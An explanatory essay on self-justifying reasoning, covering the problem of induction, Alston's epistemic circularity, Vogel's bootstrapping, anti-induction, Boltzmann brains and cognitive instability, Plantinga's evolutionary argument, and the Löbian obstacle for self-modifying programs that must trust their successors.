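The best-known case concerns *induction*, meaning inferring what we have not observed from what we have. (Mathematical induction is different. It is a method of proof.) Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished us so far, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too.

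In 1739 David Hume argued that inferences from the observed to the unobserved suppose that nature will continue on the same course. We cannot prove this supposition by logic alone, because we can imagine without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing us tomorrow. We cannot prove it from experience either, because the argument that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore remain so is itself an inference of this kind. Hume described this argument as "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

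Hume did not advise people to stop making inductive inferences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he thought we make them out of habit, and he gave rules for making them well. Philosophers did not treat his argument as a general attack on induction until the twentieth century. Gottfried Leibniz had noticed in 1670 part of the difficulty, which is that if we use induction to support the uniformity of nature, we need a further principle to support that induction, and so on without end. He concluded that reason must supply the principle.

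Probability theory does not remove the problem. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, illustrates this with an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. Suppose you think each draw has the same fixed chance of being red, and every value of this chance was equally likely at the start. The probability that the next ball is red is then 4/11. But if you think the urn began with ten balls of each colour and drawn balls are not put back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. Both calculations are correct, but they depend on different assumptions made before the first draw, and the rules of probability do not determine which assumption to make.

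### Starting without a proof

*Foundationalists* hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid counted the belief that our faculties are reliable among these. He thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable would be as ridiculous as trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. In his view we need no such proof, because we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable.

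The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this claim is unlike "all triangles have three angles", which we can see must be true. Human faculties could have been unreliable. If we appeal to common sense for assurance that they are reliable, we can ask why we should trust common sense, which brings back Reid's question about the honest man.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared our most basic assumptions to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. We can doubt one thing only by holding others fixed. Crispin Wright builds on this to argue that we are *entitled* to assume, without evidence, that our senses are reliable, because otherwise we could not investigate anything. Duncan Pritchard replies that this shows only that the assumption is practical. That seems right, and a sceptic can agree that we have to act as if our senses worked. William Alston once gave a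 similar practical defence of our most firmly established ways of forming beliefs. Lammenranta, in *Circularity and Stability*, argues that this defence fails as a way to judge our sources of belief without relying on them.

### Assuming a conclusion and using a rule

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) distinguishes two kinds of circular argument. In *logical circularity*, the conclusion is one of the premises, as in "induction works, therefore induction works". In *epistemic circularity*, no premise states the conclusion, but we have to rely on a source of belief to argue that the same source is reliable.

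Suppose someone wants to show that sight is reliable by collecting a record of its successes. On Monday a man believed there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was one. After many such cases, the record shows that 97 per cent of these beliefs were true. None of the entries states that sight is reliable, but somebody had to look to check each belief. Using a camera would not change this, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

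The argument that induction will work because it has worked before is also epistemically circular, because it uses induction to support induction. It does not assume its conclusion, since its premise is about the past and its conclusion is about the future.

Alston argues that an argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion:

1. If you seem to see a tree, and have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong, you are justified in believing that there is a tree. You do not first need a justified belief that sight is reliable.
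2. You can therefore be justified in believing the entries in the record before you are justified in believing that sight is reliable.
3. The entries support the conclusion in the ordinary way, as a good sample supports a generalisation.
4. So the argument can give you a justification for trusting sight that you did not have before.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Suppose a critic replies that seeing the tree is not enough, and that you also need a justified belief that sight is reliable. Alston asks why the two together would then be enough, without a further belief that this combination is reliable. The critic has to keep adding conditions forever or stop somewhere. If stopping is acceptable, Alston sees no reason not to stop at seeing the tree.

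Alston admits that the argument cannot persuade people who really doubt their sight, because they will not accept the entries in the record. It may help people who rely on their sight but wonder whether they have any good reason to. It also cannot give us what he calls *full reflective justification*, where we show that every premise we use is justified, along with every premise we use to show that, and so on. Anyone who attempts this soon needs the original conclusion as a premise. Alston compares justifying a belief to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any particular thing, but we cannot also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

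In 1993 he added the more worrying point that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record could be used to show this in exactly the same way. The argument therefore does not help us find out which sources deserve trust, since a fortune-teller could use it equally well.

### A gauge that checks itself

Alston's first step fits well with *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. Reliabilism is a form of *externalism*, the view that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example that seems to show that reliabilism makes justification too easy to get.

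Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and never checks the tank in any other way. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes, on that basis alone, that the tank is full. She puts the reading and this belief together and concludes that the gauge is right today. On another day it reads "half", and she concludes in the same way that it is right again. After many days, the gauge has a perfect record by her count, and she infers that it is reliable.

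According to reliabilism, each step is justified, because her eyesight, the gauge and (we may suppose) inference from a large sample are all reliable. But she has obviously not tested the gauge. If it had been stuck on "full" for a month, she would have recorded every reading that month as correct. Vogel calls her procedure *bootstrapping*.

The fault is not in generalising from the sample. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She then needs only one reading, which she takes to be correct, to deduce that the gauge is always right.

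Titelbaum thinks the problem is that her investigation could not have counted against the gauge. He calls an investigation *no-lose* if the investigator starts without justification for a claim but knows in advance that she will end up justified in believing it if it is true, and that she cannot end up justified in believing it is false. He argues that, with rare exceptions, no correct theory of justification allows no-lose investigations.

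His other example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he has not. Even if every story is true, the king learns nothing from them, because he arranged to hear the same kind of story either way.

Barnett thinks that the problem starts earlier, and that one should not rely on a questionable source about *anything*, including the fuel in the tank. That seems a reasonable rule for Roxanne, who could check the fuel with a dipstick instead. But if we apply it to sight, memory and inference all at once, we have nothing left to check them with and return to Pyrrhonian skepticism.

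Stewart Cohen argues that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. James Van Cleve argues that a theory that rules out bootstrapping altogether leads to scepticism. *Coherentists*, who hold that beliefs justify each other when they fit together well enough, face the problem too, because Roxanne's beliefs about the gauge, the tank and the gauge's accuracy fit together perfectly.

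There may be some middle ground. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends modest restrictions on this sort of reasoning rather than a ban. Titelbaum's test also suggests how we might tell acceptable checks from unacceptable ones, because people who check their eyesight by looking again sometimes discover an error, while Roxanne's way of checking the gauge could never have revealed one.

### Rivals that also recommend themselves

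If we may use induction to defend induction, then someone may defend the opposite rule in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When we ask why they keep using a method that has always failed, they answer that its past failures make it more likely to work next time.

> Induction has usually succeeded, so it will usually succeed.
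>
> Anti-induction has usually failed, so it will usually succeed.

Each draws its conclusion by the rule that it defends.

Some versions of anti-induction are self-contradictory. Suppose an anti-inductivist calculates the probability that the next ball is red as 1 minus the share of past draws that were red, and does the same for every other colour. If the urn contains balls of three colours, the three probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. But halving them all removes the contradiction, so logic does not rule out anti-induction in general.

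Anti-induction has a stranger weakness, which is that nobody could go on relying on it in a world where it worked. People who use it trust it while it is doing badly, so if it began to succeed, they would have to expect it to fail. Induction doesn't have this problem, because its users trust it while it is doing well and, by its own rule, would give it up if it did badly for long enough. To the rest of us this looks like a decisive objection to anti-induction, but an anti-inductivist would be unmoved, since they count a bad record as a reason to use the method.

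Reliabilists can distinguish the two arguments by what the world is like, even though the arguments look alike. If nature is in fact regular, induction is reliable and its argument justifies its conclusion, while the argument for anti-induction does not. Richard Fumerton objects that one cannot use induction to justify induction, and that a theory that permits it must be false. It seems fairer to say that reliabilism explains how we could be justified in trusting induction, but not how to find out whether our method is the reliable one without using induction again.

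*Immodest Inductive Methods*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1971), makes the idea of a self-recommending method precise. Lewis defines an inductive method as any systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. We can use such a method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He compares choosing a method to choosing between consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. You could not use their rankings to pick a magazine without first deciding whose ranking to trust.

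Lewis argues that a good method must be immodest, meaning that it rates itself at least as accurate as any other. If the method you trust implies that another is more accurate, then trusting it means switching to the other one. But an immodest method can still be unreliable. A fortune-teller can ask her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable and get the answer yes.

He tested how much this requirement rules out, using a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose we have observed *s* things, of which *sᵢ* were of kind *i*, and there are *k* kinds in all. The probability that the next thing is of kind *i* is then

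> (sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

This is equivalent to adding λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds. With a larger λ, the real observations change the estimate more slowly. With three red balls in nine draws, two colours and λ = 2, the formula gives 4/11, which was the first answer in the urn example.

Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimated frequencies, and proved that for any sample exactly one value of λ makes the method immodest. But immodesty is a poor way to choose a method, because that value is 0 if all the balls drawn so far have the same colour. After drawing a single red ball, a person using this value would be certain that the next ball was red.

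Lewis thought the problem was most likely his measure of accuracy. In 1972 Stephen Spielman showed that if estimates of accuracy leave out situations the evidence has ruled out, every method in the family is immodest. So immodesty either picks out an absurd method or does not narrow the choice at all, depending on how one measures accuracy.

### Yudkowsky's case for going round the loop

Yudkowsky accepts that the justification for induction is ultimately circular, but thinks we should use it anyway. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question that we can answer by asking how well brains work and on which problems. Natural selection gives us some reason to doubt our brains, because they evolved for life on the savanna, not for mathematics. It also gives us some reason to trust them, because animals that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before would not have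 survived long.

We have to use our present minds to examine whether our reasoning is reliable, since we have nothing else. Yudkowsky sees no advantage in pretending otherwise, because we would only reason less well. He doubts that anyone will find a justification that assumes nothing, and remarks that no argument can persuade a rock. He thinks it is a mistake to exempt any assumption from scrutiny. We may use induction while we examine induction, as long as we are prepared to change it if it does badly.

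He argues that this does not excuse every circular argument, using the example of a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One states that everything on the sheet is true, and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing about helium atoms influenced what someone wrote there, so it would be a miracle if the figure were right. Eyes and brains, however, developed through contact with the world, and we can explain how they might have come to represent it fairly well.

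In *My Kind of Reflection*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky traces his view to a practical problem about an AI system that can rewrite its own program, including the part that performs induction. When such a system considers removing that part, it should predict the results as well as it can, which means using induction. He thinks the view that induction is unjustifiable would be a bad guide for the system. He also distinguishes the question of *whether* induction works, which we may use induction to answer, from the question of *why* it works. Answering the second question with "because it works" would be circular in the bad sense.

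Biologists arrived at the story about eyes, brains and evolution by induction. An anti-inductivist would therefore reject it, so it cannot serve as neutral ground between the two methods. Yudkowsky does not claim that it can. He wants to get closer to the truth, not to win an argument against an opponent who accepts nothing. Sceptics can grant that he reasons as well as anyone could and still deny that he has shown his beliefs to be justified. Much of the disagreement is about whether a justification has to persuade someone who trusts none of our methods or help people who already reason to reason better. Nothing can do the first, but Yudkowsky's loop can do the second, unlike the sheet of paper.

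He also concedes that people attached to a bad circle will call it a reflective loop, and that he had not formally defined the difference between the two.

### Why logic is stricter

A reader's comment on the essay approaches that missing definition through three formal systems that Yudkowsky had compared elsewhere. The first, PA, uses its own axioms and rules but does not include the general claim that they are trustworthy. The second, which he calls PA+1, adds the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, but does not assume the same of PA+1. The third, "Self-PA", assumes that whatever Self-PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it proves every statement and is therefore inconsistent.

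The comment concludes that Yudkowsky allows us to *use* induction to support the claim that induction works, but not to use the *claim* that induction works to support itself. This is close to Alston's distinction between epistemic and logical circularity. The distinction doesn't separate good methods from bad ones, because an anti-inductivist also uses a rule without assuming the conclusion. Yudkowsky admitted that using induction to endorse induction looks uncomfortably like Self-PA, but he had not managed to prove it inconsistent and suspected it might be valid.

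A consistent system as strong as PA cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. But it is far too easy to use an informal method to support its own reliability. A fortune-teller can ask her crystal ball whether it is reliable and see "yes". One reason for the difference is that nothing else has to follow from that "yes", while the rules of PA are exact, so a new axiom has definite consequences throughout the system. If such a system could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would be inconsistent.

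The ancient problem of the criterion has little to do with completeness. Presburger's theory of addition is complete, consistent and decidable, and one can still ask why anyone should believe its axioms. Some people nevertheless describe the problem in Gödel's terms. One forum post, also called *Epistemic Circularity*, claims that no way of knowing can be both complete and consistent.

### What a self-check can find

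Testing a method by its own standards can show that it is unreliable, even though passing the test doesn't prove that it is reliable. A stick looks bent when half of it is in water and straight when we pull it out. Unless the stick has changed shape, one of those appearances was misleading, and we can find this out using sight alone. Similarly, two contradictory memories cannot both be right. If inductive predictions began to fail everywhere, induction would give us a reason to stop relying on it.

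How strongly passing a test supports a method depends on how often bad methods would fail it. Suppose that half of the methods we might be using are good and that the good ones always pass. If the bad ones always pass too, as with Roxanne's way of testing her gauge, passing leaves the chance that ours is good at 50 per cent. If only one bad method in ten passes, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. We have to estimate these figures, however, with the same faculties we are testing.

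Alvin Goldman applies a similar idea to eyesight. If our eyes went wrong at random, we would see inconsistent things and notice. But if they went wrong systematically, so that every look confirmed the one before, no amount of looking would reveal the fault. Yudkowsky makes the same point about maps. Five accurate maps of a city will agree, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it.

By examining our own reasoning, we can also use a flawed standard to find a better one. To most people, an angry god seems a simpler explanation of lightning than a set of differential equations. Scientists who preferred simple explanations eventually learned enough about nature to decide that the equations were simpler, and they changed their idea of simplicity to match.

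A theory about the world can fail a test of this kind too, if it implies that the observations supporting it are probably unreliable.

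## What if our best theory of the universe says our evidence is unreliable?

Some theories that fit astronomers' observations imply that nearly everyone with your present memories and experiences is a brain that formed by accident a moment ago. If you are one of these brains, the observations you remember reading about probably never took place, so you have lost your reason for believing the theory.

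### Brains that form by chance

A *Boltzmann brain* is a conscious arrangement of matter, with false memories, that random motion has assembled. It is named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained heat by the random motion of particles. The *entropy* of a system measures how many arrangements of its particles would look the same to us. A gas can fill a room in far more ways than it can squeeze into a corner, so it has higher entropy when spread out. According to the *second law of thermodynamics*, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, but Boltzmann took this to be overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, gives the example of a gas with 10²⁴ molecules. The chance that they are all in the left half of their container is ½ raised to the power 10²⁴, which is tiny but not zero.

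In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might have reached its highest entropy long ago, and that we live in a rare region where entropy has fallen by chance. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that small falls in entropy are exponentially more common than large ones, so if a random universe contains physicists, everything else in it should be as disordered as possible. A single brain with false memories of a galaxy is far more likely to form by chance than the galaxy itself.

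The problem returned in 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) explains that, if so, matter will thin out forever but space will never become perfectly cold. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that the event horizon around us gives off very faint radiation, at roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. In the far future, the universe may therefore resemble Boltzmann's gas, with unlimited time for rare accidents.

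Carroll estimates that such brains form at a rate of about e^(−10^66), a number so small that the units of space and time make no difference. A universe that lasted only as long as ours has so far would almost certainly contain none. But one that lasted e^(10^122) seconds would contain about e^(10^122) of them, and at most about 10^124 ordinary observers. The gap is so large that it hardly matters what exactly counts as a brain.

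Physicists still don't know whether our universe will produce any Boltzmann brains. Carroll, Kim Boddy and Jason Pollack have argued that empty space settles into a quantum state in which nothing happens, so no brains form, but other physicists dispute this. Norton doubts that theorems about gas in a box apply to brains in a quantum universe that may be infinite.

### The argument that you are one

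Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, divide the argument into two steps.

1. Suppose that ordinary scientific evidence supports a theory on which Boltzmann brains with exactly your experiences vastly outnumber ordinary observers with those experiences.
2. You cannot tell which of these observers you are, so you should treat yourself as a random one. You are therefore almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

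The second step relies on a *principle of indifference*: if several observers in the same world have the same evidence as you, you should think it equally likely that you are any one of them.

Carroll points out that arms and rooms can form by chance, just as a brain floating in space can, so having arms and sitting in a room doesn't show that you are not a random fluctuation. Most observers who see arms and a room are in fluctuations just large enough to include them. Pointing a radio telescope at the sky twice doesn't settle the question either. A random pattern should have vanished by the second look, but most observers who remember seeing the same pattern twice are also products of chance, and so is their memory of the first look.

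### Cognitive instability

Carroll argues that theories on which Boltzmann brains dominate have *cognitive instability*, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If you come to believe such a theory, you must conclude that your knowledge of physics probably arose in your head by chance, and then you have no reason to believe the theory. In Carroll's words, such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". His objection does not rely on evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains, which he does not think we have. He recommends giving these theories a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before looking at any evidence. He says cosmologists should modify or replace a promising theory if it turns out to be unstable.

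Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, reports two objections to Carroll's rule. Matthew Kotzen imagines a conspiracy that controls all of your evidence, including your evidence about the conspiracy. You could never have good evidence that it existed, but the idea might still be plausible enough to deserve more than a negligible probability. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a machine that will create huge numbers of deceived people in a computer simulation if its sensors detect a nuclear war. Carroll's rule appears to give almost no probability to a future in which most observers are deceived. It would follow that we could prevent nuclear war by building the machine, or that something would mysteriously stop us from building it.

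Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, use probability theory to work out what instability implies. Let R be the claim that our records of the past are reliable, and B the claim that we are Boltzmann brains. The reasoning is unstable if R makes B very probable but B makes R very improbable, for example

> P(B | R) = 0.99 and P(R | B) = 0.01.

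These two figures are consistent. Both P(B | R) × P(R) and P(R | B) × P(B) equal the probability that R and B are both true, so P(R) is 1/99 of P(B) and cannot exceed about 1 per cent. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that our records are probably reliable. At least one of the three assumptions must then be wrong, but the mathematics does not determine which, so instability does not show that B is false.

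In a 2023 argument that Dogramaci and Schoenfield discuss, David Wallace gets a result closer to Carroll's by assuming from the start that our evidence is reliable. If our evidence is 99 per cent likely to be reliable overall, but only 1 per cent likely to be reliable if some theory is true, then that theory can be at most about 1 per cent probable. People who already trust their records therefore have a good reason to reject the theory, though a sceptic would still have no reason to trust those records.

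### The pill that scrambles labels

Elga (2025) points out in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that believing you are *not* a Boltzmann brain also looks unstable. If you are an ordinary human, you can trust the cosmological evidence. But that evidence may support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, in which case the principle of indifference implies that you are probably one of them.

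He uses a simpler case to argue that this is an illusion. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, and then read the label. According to the label, the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you have taken Labelscramble, you cannot trust what you read, but if you haven't, you can trust it, and it implies that you have.

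The right conclusion depends on what you thought possible before you read the label. Elga considers three versions.

- You were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. You would then never have this experience without taking the drug, so you can be certain that you took it.
- You also gave a small chance to many other odd possibilities, such as a different hallucinogen, a mislabelled bottle or failing eyes. If there are twenty of these, all equally likely to produce this experience, you should be confident that something odd is going on, but each explanation gets only about 5 per cent.
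- You knew that mislabelled bottles always carry the name of a real drug, whereas Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. Even with only letters and spaces, there are about 10^143 such strings, and nearly all are gibberish. Reading a sensible label is then almost conclusive evidence that you have *not* taken Labelscramble.

In the first version, what you see is evidence that your eyes are malfunctioning, and it also happens to be accurate. Treating it as evidence isn't self-defeating, because you only need to know how likely this experience was with and without the drug, and you can know that without trusting your eyes.

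Elga applies the same method to cosmology. If the principle of indifference is false, you can believe that you are an ordinary human in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. If it is true, the main possibilities are that you are a Boltzmann brain in a large universe, or that you are a human in a universe too small to contain any and your cosmological evidence is misleading. Misleading evidence is unlikely, but it is far less unlikely than a Boltzmann brain having experiences as orderly as yours, since nothing makes such a brain's experiences orderly. Norton notes that random memories of whether the sun rose on each day of last year could take 2³⁶⁵ forms, and the sun rises every day in only one of them. So you should probably conclude that the universe is small. The reasoning stops there, because that conclusion gives you no new reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain.

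If the evidence for a large universe were strong enough to outweigh even this, you would also have to take other odd explanations seriously, such as that you are insane or that scientists are conspiring to deceive you. As in the second version of the pill case, you would have no reason to settle on Boltzmann brains in particular.

Elga shows that a person can reach a stable view, but he does not claim to settle which view is correct. The pill is also an imperfect comparison, because the drug cannot have affected what you learned about pills and labels before you took it. If you may be a Boltzmann brain, all your experience is in doubt, so the starting probabilities must come from somewhere other than experience.

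### Believing in the brains without being one

Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept the first step of the argument and reject the second. They think you could believe that the universe contains countless copies of your brain and still be confident that you are not one of them. If E is all of your evidence, then

> P(brain | E) / P(human | E) = P(brain) / P(human) × P(E | brain) / P(E | human).

Suppose that before you heard about this cosmology, you put the odds that you were a Boltzmann brain at 1 to 100. For your evidence to raise those odds to even, it would have to be 100 times more likely for a Boltzmann brain than for a human. It is less likely for a Boltzmann brain, which could have any jumble of experiences, so your evidence lowers the odds that you are one.

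Even if your evidence supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and such a universe makes it more likely that you are one, your evidence need not support the claim that you are one. Suppose a roulette ball has landed on 1 or 2. That supports the claim that it landed on 2 or 3, and landing on 2 or 3 would support the claim that it landed on 3 or 4. But landing on 1 or 2 rules out 3 or 4.

They also argue that the principle of indifference has an absurd consequence. If the principle is true, no evidence could make it probable that nearly all observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, *even on the assumption that you are an ordinary human with working senses*. Surely such a person could find this out by looking. This also counts against Carroll, because if you assume you are such a person, believing in the brains is not unstable, so instability cannot explain why evidence for them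 should be powerless.

However, the principle has defenders. Maggiani cites an argument by David Builes about two observers in the same world who have the same evidence. The hypothesis that you are the first observer is no simpler than the hypothesis that you are the second, and it explains no more, so it is hard to see why you should prefer it.

Maggiani suggests limiting how far we trust the cosmological theory. Physicists already use theories that work well at ordinary distances but break down at very short ones. Similarly, the standard theory of cosmology may be reliable over the roughly 14 billion years for which astronomers have tested it, but not over the more than 10^(10^66) years that Boltzmann brains would need. This seems the most sensible response in practice, but it does not settle what we should believe if we ever had good evidence that the theory holds forever.

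Markus Müller gives a more radical answer in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. Müller holds that you are a pattern of information that all these brains and humans share, not any one of them. He also holds that your most likely next experiences are the ones that continue the pattern in a regular way. On this view, you should expect life to go on as usual, however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that it is unclear what moves from one pattern to the next. If it is a self, there must be a definite number of selves, and Müller's solution depends on there being no such number.

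Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that we have already answered the traditional sceptic, so they can start with a low probability that we are Boltzmann brains. They show that modern cosmology adds no new reason for doubt, but they don't show that our memories are reliable.

### Memory, the second law and the low-entropy past

Physicists usually reply that memories are reliable because entropy has been rising since the Big Bang. Wolpert and colleagues find that this reply is circular.

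1. We rely on the second law when we trust records. Footprints on a beach are evidence that somebody walked there earlier, not that somebody will walk there tomorrow, and every kind of record that physicists understand seems to owe this difference to rising entropy.
2. Our evidence for the second law consists of records of past experiments.
3. The basic laws of motion make no distinction between past and future. If all we know is that entropy is low now, they imply that it was probably higher earlier as well as later. To explain why it was lower earlier, physicists add the *past hypothesis*, that the universe began with very low entropy.
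4. Our evidence for the past hypothesis consists of astronomical records, which we trust because of the second law.

The argument for Boltzmann brains has a similar fault. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, object that it uses laws of physics we learned from records and then disregards those records. They compare this to a murder trial in which the court sees a video of Bob at the scene but not a second video in which a robber fires Bob's gun. They accept that our ordinary picture of the world is circular, as long as it is coherent and makes successful predictions.

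The 2025 paper is more cautious. Wolpert and colleagues treat the entropy of the universe as a quantity that changes at random according to a rule that is the same at all times and in both directions of time. This rule alone does not determine the history of entropy. We also have to specify one or more moments at which we take the entropy as given, and the competing hypotheses differ in which moments they use.

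| Hypothesis | When entropy is taken as given | What probably happened before now | Are our records reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann brain | Now | Entropy was higher than it is now | No |
| "1000 CE" | The year 1000 | Entropy has risen since 1000 but was higher before then | Only back to about 1000 |
| Past hypothesis | Around the Big Bang | Entropy has risen ever since | Yes |
| Both ends fixed | Around the Big Bang and now | Entropy has risen overall, but may have dipped very recently | Mostly |

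Wolpert and colleagues argue that the calculation should include every value of entropy we have good reason to believe. We know the present value at least as well as the value near the Big Bang, so it should include both. This rules out the usual Boltzmann brain hypothesis, which leaves out the value near the Big Bang, but also counts against the usual past hypothesis, which leaves out the present value.

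But we can include the Big Bang only if we already trust astronomical records, and using records to show that records are reliable is circular. Wolpert and colleagues therefore treat the reliability of records as a matter of prior belief, meaning the probabilities we assign before considering the evidence. They take no side on whether we are Boltzmann brains, but they think it would be very hard to justify prior probabilities that rule out the possibility.

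They even suggest that before astronomers discovered the Big Bang, scientists should have considered the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as probable as the second law. That seems too strong because their model uses only the amount of entropy at each moment, whereas Elga, Dogramaci and Schoenfield also count the orderly content of our experiences as evidence against our being Boltzmann brains.

The 1000 CE hypothesis is a problem for Carroll because, if it were true, our records of every physics experiment since the year 1000 would be reliable, and we could trust the laws we learned from them. But the hypothesis is still partly unstable. Light from distant galaxies was already on its way to us in the year 1000, so under this hypothesis its pattern probably arose by chance. Anyone who accepted the hypothesis because of what astronomers have learned about distant galaxies would be undermining their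 own evidence.

### Plantinga's argument about evolution

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga makes a similar charge against a much more widely held view. He argues that it is self-defeating to believe in both evolution and *naturalism*, by which he means the view that there is no God or anything like God. Internet Infidels, a website about religion, quotes Charles Darwin's related "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals are trustworthy.

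Merricks (2002) outlines the argument in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*. R now stands for the claim that your mental faculties are reliable, N for naturalism, and E for evolution.

1. P(R | N and E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. If you believe N and E, this gives you a reason to stop believing R.
3. Nothing can remove that reason, because you would have to use the faculties in question to remove it.
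4. You therefore have a reason to give up everything you believe, including N.

Plantinga recommends giving up naturalism and keeping evolution, with God guiding it.

He supports the first step by arguing that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever the animal believes. In one of his examples, an early human wants to pet a tiger and believes the best way to do so is to run away from it. This person survives as well as someone who runs away out of fear.

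Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, replies that what a belief is about is not independent of the behaviour that goes with it. If a brain state regularly sends thirsty animals south, for example, it can hardly be the belief that the only water is to the north. Law argues that if such links exist, natural selection will favour true beliefs, even if a belief's content has no effect on what an animal does. This seems a strong reply for beliefs about water and tigers, but it is weaker for beliefs about cosmology or God, which made little difference to whether our ancestors survived.

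Plantinga also had a "preliminary argument" that works like Wallace's. He argued that our faculties are reliable, that naturalism and evolution make this improbable, and that naturalism and evolution are therefore probably not both true. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober criticised both arguments in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism* (1998). In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded that in the preliminary argument he had confused how probable it is in itself that our faculties are reliable with how probable it is given everything else we know. He maintained that the main argument was unaffected.

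The same distinction is also a problem for the main argument. Naturalists know much more than N and E. Their evidence about how eyes and brains work, and how often they go wrong, could make R probable even if N and E alone do not. Plantinga can object that they gathered this evidence with the very faculties in doubt, but people who believe in God also used their faculties to reach that belief. A forum post called *Probabilistic self-defeat arguments* points out that one could turn the argument against belief in a creator by counting possible creators who do not give people true beliefs. A believer can add that God wants us to have true beliefs, but a naturalist can equally add that natural selection favoured such beliefs.

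The case against Boltzmann brain theories is stronger than Plantinga's argument from evolution. Those theories by themselves imply that most observers with our memories have memories unconnected with the past. Evolution implies that our minds are unreliable only if we add a disputed claim about belief and behaviour.

### What a theory gains by passing

A theory passes the test of stability if we can believe it without losing our reasons for believing it. A theory can pass without being true. Newton's theory of gravity passes, although it is not exactly true, and so does a fortune-teller's belief in her crystal ball.

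Carroll describes a more worrying example, in which a universe avoids Boltzmann brains because empty space is unstable and a bubble of a different kind of space destroys everything before any brains can form. About one bubble would have to appear in each region the size of the observable universe over a period equal to the universe's present age. The Earth would then have roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of being destroyed each century. Such a theory would let us trust our memories, but our wish to trust them is not evidence that these bubbles exist.

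A theory can still become more probable when its rivals fail. Suppose we give three theories probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and then discard the first because it is unstable. The other two rise to 60 and 40 per cent. But the second is still one and a half times as probable as the third, so the test does not help us choose between them. For that we need ordinary evidence, such as measurements of whether the energy of empty space is constant.

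## Can a reasoner trust itself if it settles for probabilities?

Someone who waits for astronomers to make better measurements before choosing between two theories trusts their future self to draw the right conclusion from the new data. This kind of trust is surprisingly hard to build into a reasoner that accepts only what it can prove.

### Programs that replace themselves

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a paper about self-modifying programs. Suppose a program acts only after proving in PA that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. It cannot check the new program's actions one by one, because if it could work them out in advance, it would not need a faster program. It needs a general guarantee:

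> For every action, if PA proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The program therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

A stronger system can justify trust in a weaker one. PA+1, for example, is PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, so a program that uses PA+1 could approve a successor that uses PA. But that successor could approve only a program that uses an even weaker system, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

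According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite sequences of programs in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen strength. The paper proposes a simpler solution in which the successor can think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

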